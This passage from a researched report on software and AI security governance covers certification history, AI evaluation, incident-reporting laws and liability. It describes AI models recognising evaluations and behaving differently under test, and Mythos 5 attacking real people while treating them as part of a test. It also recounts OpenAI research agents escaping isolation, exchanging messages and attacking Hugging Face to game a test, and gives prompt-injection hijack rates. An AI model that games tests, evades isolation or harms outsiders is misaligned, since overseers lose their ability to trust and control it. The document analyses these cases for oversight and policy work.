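Ordinary controls look more promising at the other steps. Segal recommends running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. That would have contained the coding test. Binance could have required a second person to approve any new program that could move money. The attackers controlled three engineers' computers, so approval would have had to come from someone outside that group or from a separate device. A limit on how much the wallets could send in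 an hour would have reduced the loss even if the other controls had failed.

So ordinary access control would probably have prevented the theft or made it far smaller, without any advance in AI security. This is easy to say in hindsight, and Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

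### When a checklist replaces security

A common objection to all these processes is that companies learn to satisfy the process instead of protecting their customers. In June, Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, which would have passed most checklists, but the attackers still used what they had learned. Progress reports can have the same weakness. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), on its current security programme, lists three objectives at their target, three nearly there and twelve with significant progress. Those numbers measure how much of its plan Microsoft judges it has carried out.

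Microsoft accepts part of the objection in its guidance on AI. It warns against policies that people mechanically tick off, and prefers examples and reusable designs that engineers can adapt. This is sensible advice for large teams with security specialists, but a company like Quillbill's vendor may have nobody to adapt them and would be better off with a few firm rules.

Checklists work well for known mistakes with known remedies. "Use parameterised queries" is a good item because it takes no judgement and a reviewer can check it in the code. "Complete a threat model" is a poor item because a team can fill in the form without thinking. For the support assistant, the vendor could replace it with a test that can fail, such as checking that the hostile script retrieves no accounts from another shop. The test can still miss threats nobody thought of, so someone has to add to it after every incident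 and near miss.

Security work inside companies depends on people reporting their mistakes. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means telling the employer about the interview. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports, and says almost none have done so.

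## Government guidance and product certification

Buyers can't see whether a vendor has done the security work it describes. Governments have tried to help by giving advice, judging products and setting conditions for what they buy. Suppose a tax office wants to use a product called Quillbill. CISA's suggestion that the vendor publish a contact address for vulnerability reports is guidance, which the vendor may ignore. For certification, an examiner tests a specific version of Quillbill, such as 4.2, against published criteria and confirms that it meets them. A procurement rule might forbid the tax office to buy Quillbill until the vendor has signed a statement about how it develops software.

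### The Orange Book

By 1970, the US Military Airlift Command wanted to put classified missions on the same mainframes that staff without security clearance used for ordinary cargo. Willis Ware's task force had concluded that no existing technology could safely keep those staff from the classified information. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) describes how the government first paid for research into secure operating systems, then decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria and let commercial vendors build products to meet them. Lipner had worked on the early research and reviewed the criteria before publication, so he is partly criticizing work he took part in.

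The criteria appeared in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as an official standard in December 1985. They sorted products into seven classes:

| Class | Name | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing, since this class was for products that met no higher one |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users log in and decide who may open their files |
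| C2 | Controlled access protection | The system also records who did what, and clears storage before reusing it |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | The system labels data, for example as Secret, and enforces the labels |
| B2 | Structured protection | The vendor supplies a formal model of the security rules and a clearly structured design |
| B3 | Security domains | A small, tamper-resistant core checks every access |
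| A1 | Verified design | The vendor verifies the design mathematically |

The main divide was between C2 and B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file could share it with anyone. From B1 upwards, the system enforced rules that the owner could not override, so a program handling Top Secret data could not copy it into a file that someone with only Secret clearance could read.

A1 required essentially the same protective features as B3, but much stronger evidence that they worked. The vendor had to write a formal specification of the design, show mathematically that the design obeyed the security rules, and argue that the code matched the specification. The vendor also had to search for covert channels, which are indirect ways to leak information. For example, one program might slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can time. Drafts of the criteria included a higher class,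 A2, which would have required proofs about the source code and a development team with security clearances. The final version mentioned such proofs only as a future possibility.

### Why vendors gave up on the high classes

A draft had named IBM's access control product RACF as a likely C2 system, but RACF received only C1 in 1984. According to discussions at the time, it did not prevent new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but a competing product included it and received C2.

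Other disputes were about what the criteria meant. The criteria required controls on "named objects", a phrase that was clear to the researchers who wrote it but not always to the people who applied it. Vendors and evaluators argued over whether it covered the channels that programs use to exchange messages. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one from 1988, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

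The evaluators had the final say, and by the mid-1980s they wanted detailed design documents even for C2 products. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use. Lipner calls the process "time-consuming and costly". For example, Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in the summer of 1996 but did not obtain a C2 rating for it until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

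Another problem with the high classes was that few people wanted to buy such products. Digital Equipment spent years on a high-assurance system for its VAX computers, but cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consulting firm. The criteria were based on the assumption that businesses would want mandatory labels, but businesses didn't. Even in the military, an email experiment found that a system built on these rules was almost unusable.

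In 1987 the government lowered its ambitions and required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy increased the number of completed evaluations, but they peaked at 17 in 1994. Lipner's annual figures add up to 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1.

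### The Common Criteria

The American scheme accepted only American vendors, so European countries set up their own, and vendors that sold in both places needed two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced both. By 2014, 17 countries were running evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

The new scheme saved vendors the second evaluation, but it kept the heavy documentation and the arguments over interpretation. Meanwhile, independent researchers were finding vulnerabilities in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited itself to testing specific features.

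Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, though he credits it with making vendors take security more seriously. Most major vendors added the C2 features, which are now common, but they might have done so anyway. The scheme was also designed for the wrong kind of computer for the decade that followed, since its classes were explicitly for standalone machines, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

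When an evaluation takes longer than the product cycle, the certified version has already been replaced. If evaluation takes three years and the vendor releases a new version every year, buyers must choose between a certified version that is three releases old and a current one that nobody has evaluated. Faster evaluation would have reduced this problem, but it would not have made customers want mandatory labels.

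### Rules for organisations instead of products

Later US guidance mostly concerns how organisations work, so it does not expire when a vendor releases a new version. NIST first published its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, in 2005, and it now has more than a thousand entries, including least privilege. A federal agency rates the harm that a breach of its system could cause, starts from the matching set of controls, and adapts it. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

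The current version of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from 2022, recommends that software makers prepare their staff and tools, protect their code from tampering, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. It doesn't prescribe particular tools, so a firm as small as Quillbill's vendor can use it, but compliance is hard to check for the same reason.

Through its secure-by-design campaign, which began in 2023, CISA tells vendors to take on more of their customers' security work. In 2024 it added a pledge with seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords and reducing whole classes of vulnerability. More than 200 companies signed, but CISA can't penalise those that make no progress. These programmes have been more practical than the Orange Book because ordinary vendors can follow them without delaying a product for years. There is little good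 evidence about how many break-ins they prevent.

For a few years, the US government made following part of the SSDF a condition for selling it software. After attackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, the White House budget office ordered agencies in 2022 to buy only from software producers that attested to following certain secure practices. CISA published the attestation form in March 2024. Producers signed it themselves, and usually nobody checked their answers. In January 2025, the Biden administration ordered the government to start collecting and checking evidence, but the Trump administration dropped that plan in June. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the general requirement. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each agency decides what assurance it needs from each supplier.

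This requirement took little effort, and a false signature could have had legal consequences. But without checks, a careless vendor could sign the form as easily as a careful one.

### Guidance for AI systems

Most government guidance on AI security follows the same model:

| Document | What it asks for | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Nothing directly; it classifies attacks and defences | Nobody |
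| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Additions to the SSDF for AI models, such as protecting weights and checking training data | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST control overlays for AI (proposed in 2025) | Selections from the control catalogue, adapted to particular uses of AI | Federal agencies, if they adopt them |
| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) | 13 principles, from design to the disposal of data and models | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |

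NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. It separates direct attacks from indirect prompt injection. Counts of attacks would be more useful if more people adopted this distinction.

The development profile, SP 800-218A, is written for companies that train models, companies that build products with them, and buyers. For example, it recommends that developers record where training data came from and check it for signs of poisoning. A buyer could use it as a list of questions for a supplier. NIST began the profile under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the profile was voluntary and remained in place.

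The overlays may be more practical for a deployer. NIST proposed separate ones for generative AI assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An agency that wanted an assistant to read its mail could start with the controls for that use instead of searching a thousand entries.

ETSI, a European standards body, based its document on a British code of practice. The document assigns duties to developers, operators of AI systems and those who control the data. ETSI also tells developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which deals with the Orange Book's problem. ETSI has since turned the document into a full European standard, but compliance is still voluntary.

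The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both writes about AI models and tests them. In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, its staff tested how easily planted text could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. An examiner who used only the existing attacks would have certified the agent as far safer than it was. Developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, and it does not license models for sale.

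Its British counterpart also relies on persuasion. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announces work on practices that could later inform formal standards, but says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. One partner it names is a US "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which seems to be CAISI under a new name. The Trump administration has been campaigning to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026).

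### Outside review of a developer's claims

No government examiner gives language models a class like C2 or A1. The closest equivalent is outside testing by government institutes and private organisations such as the non-profit METR. METR's most detailed recent reviews concern Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

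Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

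An Orange Book rating could not have expressed this result, that the conclusion is probably right but the evidence for it is poor. The judgement is also short-lived. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, the judgement no longer applies once a more capable model arrives.

The review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 97 days before it came out. By 1 September, METR (2026) had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was out by mid-November. A late review can still be useful, because a developer may use the same methods on its next model. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version.

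Working quickly can limit independent testing, however. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

Independence is also harder to secure than it was for government evaluators. METR wrote the October review from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. On 15 October it announced better terms, under which six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team and the company has no veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

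Evaluators can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still have to trust its judgement, much as buyers of a C2 system had to trust the evaluators.

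In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI developers, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The Orange Book supports this worry. It drew on a decade of research and its criteria looked precise, yet evaluators and vendors still could not agree on what an object was. A formal rating would be premature for misalignment today, but less so for narrower questions, such as whether an agent's software limits which accounts it can read.

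### When the product may recognise the test

All these schemes depend on a product behaving the same way for the examiner as for the customer. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and no examiner can tell from its weights how it will behave when it recognises one.

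UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives earlier figures of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits and 1–3% for the models before it, though researchers measured those differently.

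The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model was in fact being tested, and a careful model might consider that possibility everywhere. To judge how far to trust the results, an examiner needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use and whether the suspicion changes what it does.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of the cases where it does not suspect a test, and never when it does:

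| | Under test | In use, if suspicion is rare | In use, if suspicion is just as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model suspects a test | 96% | 10% | 96% |
| Dangerous acts per 1,000 cases | 0.4 | 9 | 0.4 |

An examiner who ran 1,000 tests would have a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous act. The real rate of such acts would be more than 20 times the rate under test if suspicion is rare in ordinary use, but the two rates would match if suspicion is as common there as in testing.

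Developers have published little about the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked for signals inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. Its judge found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

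Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Ivanov, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting in which a model would be used. This helps with routine tasks, but some of the most important tests involve situations that inevitably look staged. For example, if a model suddenly finds an unguarded copy of its own weights, that is good evidence that someone arranged it.

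Apollo Research (2026) asks for white-box access, which lets outside testers examine and alter the signals inside a model. Testers could suppress the signal associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is more informative than asking the model, since it may recognise a test without its output showing this. But developers would have to give outsiders very close access to their most valuable property, and suppressing a signal may also change other behaviour.

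A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. An examiner can therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

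Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. The equivalent for language models is monitoring them in ordinary use, which a certificate issued before release can't replace. An examiner can also test the software around the model with a hostile script, like the one for Quillbill's support assistant. The result doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested. Since prompt injection may be a permanent problem, that software is also the most realistic place for a lasting guarantee.

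## Legal duties, incident reports and liability

Certificates and tests provide information about a product before people rely on it. The law determines what vendors owe those people when the product fails, and for most of software's history vendors owed them almost nothing.

### Licences and the first notification law

A software licence typically supplies the program "as is" and limits any damages to the price. American courts have mostly enforced such terms. A construction firm called Mortenson bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in the program it used to prepare the bid. The vendor had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence, so Mortenson could recover only what it had paid for the program. Customers seldom succeed by suing for negligence either, because courts rarely award negligence damages for purely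 financial losses. A shop that lost $4,000 through Quillbill's invoice page would probably have to bear the loss itself.

The first legal duty with a wide effect was to tell people when their data had been stolen. In April 2002 someone broke into a data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 California state employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. That year California passed a breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003. It requires organisations to tell residents when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted details about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. The original law set no fixed deadline, but since January 2026 organisations have generally had 30 days.

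The law made failures public without prescribing any security measures. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as customers. It first notified only the affected Californians. The resulting anger helped persuade other states to pass similar laws, and all fifty states had one by 2018.

Data breach disclosure laws have had a modest measured effect on identity theft. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, using data from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Notifying people after their data has been stolen can prevent only some of the harm. But the laws also produced a public record of breaches, which researchers and insurers had lacked.

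### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by regulating the product, requiring manufacturers to build in security and handle vulnerabilities. Most of its rules apply only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting products they sell in the EU, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Organisations that support open-source projects have a similar duty to the extent that they take part in development.

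| | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, points out that the two deadlines in the last row start from different events. A manufacturer that needs six months to write a patch has six months and 14 days to file its final report on the vulnerability, while the deadline for an incident doesn't depend on when a fix is ready.

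The reports go through one website to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The national team normally passes a report on to its counterparts in other countries, but according to the European Commission, it can delay this on security grounds in exceptional circumstances.

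Suppose Quillbill has customers in France. When the researcher reports the flaw in the invoice page, the vendor doesn't have to report it to the authorities, because nobody is known to have exploited it. If the vendor then finds that thieves have been downloading invoices this way, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and also inform affected users. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

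The Act covers some products that contain language models. It covers an email program that customers install, even if the program's assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor would plausibly have to report a prompt injection that thieves use to steal mail. The Act generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

### Why a system needs both kinds of report

A vulnerability report describes a weakness that perhaps nobody has used, while an incident report describes something that has gone wrong. The researcher's report let Quillbill's vendor repair the invoice page, but it could not show whether thieves had already used the weakness. A shop's report of stolen invoices would show the harm but might give no clue to the cause.

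A vendor that receives only vulnerability reports can't easily tell which of a hundred weaknesses is hurting people, which is why CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities is so useful. But if people report only incidents, a weakness goes unreported until it has harmed someone. Language models make both problems worse. A reporting system built for vulnerabilities may have no place for the case of a patient who takes a double dose on a chatbot's advice. And nobody should wait for an incident before reporting a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a nerve agent.

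### What AI developers must report

The laws written for AI mostly concern incidents. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an early example of mandatory reporting. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for meeting it. The main US texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

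| Text | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | August 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, mostly to December 2027 |
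| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, to California's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
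| RAISE Act | The same developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
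2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

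The first three are very high thresholds. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not qualify. Illinois and Connecticut have enacted laws with the same threshold for catastrophe, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, while a New Jersey bill would set it at 25 deaths.

New York's deadline looks much stricter than California's 15 days, and it can also start sooner. California's period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, while New York's can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer therefore can't delay New York's deadline by prolonging its investigation.

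Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they are up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both laws impose these penalties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of models above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but neither law sets a civil penalty if they don't. Deployers have no reporting duty under either law unless they also trained such a model. If Quillbill's support assistant leaked customer data, any duty its vendor had to report the leak would come from breach notification laws.

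New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Unlike breach notifications, which go to the victims, these incident reports are confidential. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a weakness that still exists, but a company that has built a product on the model involved might never learn of the incident. The states can share reports with other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing so through an existing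 platform for financial regulators.

### A serious jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading chatbot to explain, accurately and in detail, how to make a nerve agent, and she tells only the developer. None of the laws in the table would clearly require the developer to report it. The AI Act's reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, and the first three American definitions apply only if there has been harm. The fourth doesn't require harm, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, and in this case a user manipulated the model.

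The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities doesn't apply either. Even if the chatbot were part of a covered product and the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, no malicious person has exploited it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do impose an indirect duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and both states can penalise those that don't. If a developer has promised in its framework to respond to dangerous jailbreaks within a week, it breaks the law by ignoring this one. Large developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore take a legal risk by announcing that its safeguards had never failed, though it could stay silent.

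The bill that Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced in June 2026 comes closer to filling the gap, because it covers flaws as well as harm. It proposes a NIST database that would take such reports. A law could also require developers to report confirmed universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction confidentially to a government body within a few days. Outside testers keep finding universal jailbreaks, so there would be enough reports to be informative, but probably few enough for a small expert staff to read.

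### Voluntary sharing

Companies can also share information with each other. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries set up information sharing and analysis centres, starting with banks in 1999. A bank that sees a new kind of attack sends the others a description so they can block it. Fear of lawsuits kept some companies from sharing, and in 2015 Congress gave legal protection to those that shared information about cyber threats in approved ways. That protection lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025.

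The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The plan set no opening date, and the centre does not appear to have become an established channel. It would share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure, so it might not help a researcher who has found a jailbreak.

AI developers already have the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it. That is a small request, and without this information outsiders can't tell whether members share information often or not at all.

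On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines, and signatories face no penalty for failing to report an incident. It may still be useful as a list of contacts.

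### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important test of these arrangements so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. Narayan explains that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

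METR concluded in its independent investigation that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. They reached the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

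Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring it. On either account, no outsider had told the agents to attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

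OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had the agents' records. It announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August, in which it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. The exception for tests may not protect OpenAI, because it designed this test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of its staff. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely got past its barriers, and that this deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A law on loss of control should make it clearer whether a company must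 report that several hundred of its agents attacked another company.

### What the states allege

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights shared by the whole community. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its precautions.

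The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It described the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

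OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of hiding the July attack, but it doesn't explain the difference between 80 and 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but this is hard to judge without a common definition of losing control.

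California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

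Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, beginning with Florida on 1 June. Florida's complaint names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

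No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, but whether the company broke the law is undecided. An earlier case hints at how courts might treat product liability claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, treating the app as a product at that stage. The parties settled before a final ruling.

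### Damages and the fear of a written record

The argument for making Quillbill's vendor liable applies here too, and Europe is moving towards liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless, and a licence can't exclude the claim. The directive doesn't cover companies or purely financial loss, so Quillbill's shops would still get no compensation under it.

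The opposite argument is that liability can make developers avoid learning about dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this of developers that ignore jailbreak reports. Suppose a reported jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and blocking it would cost $500,000. Victims would have a 20% chance of proving negligence if the developer never opened the report, but a 60% chance if it read the report and did nothing.

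| | Expected cost to the developer | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the report unread | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Read it and do nothing | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Read it and block the jailbreak | $500,000 | $0 |

A developer that cares only about money doesn't read the report. Abolishing liability would not help, because the developer would then have no financial reason to block the jailbreak either. A better rule would treat a developer as knowing whatever a competent reader of its reports would know. Ignoring the report would then cost $600,000, so blocking the jailbreak would be the cheapest choice. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would have the same effect by raising the cost of ignoring the report to $1 million. But it would also make developers pay for jailbreaks that nobody could have prevented, and might lead them to withhold useful models.

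In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, which one of its spokespeople called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later retreated from its support, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

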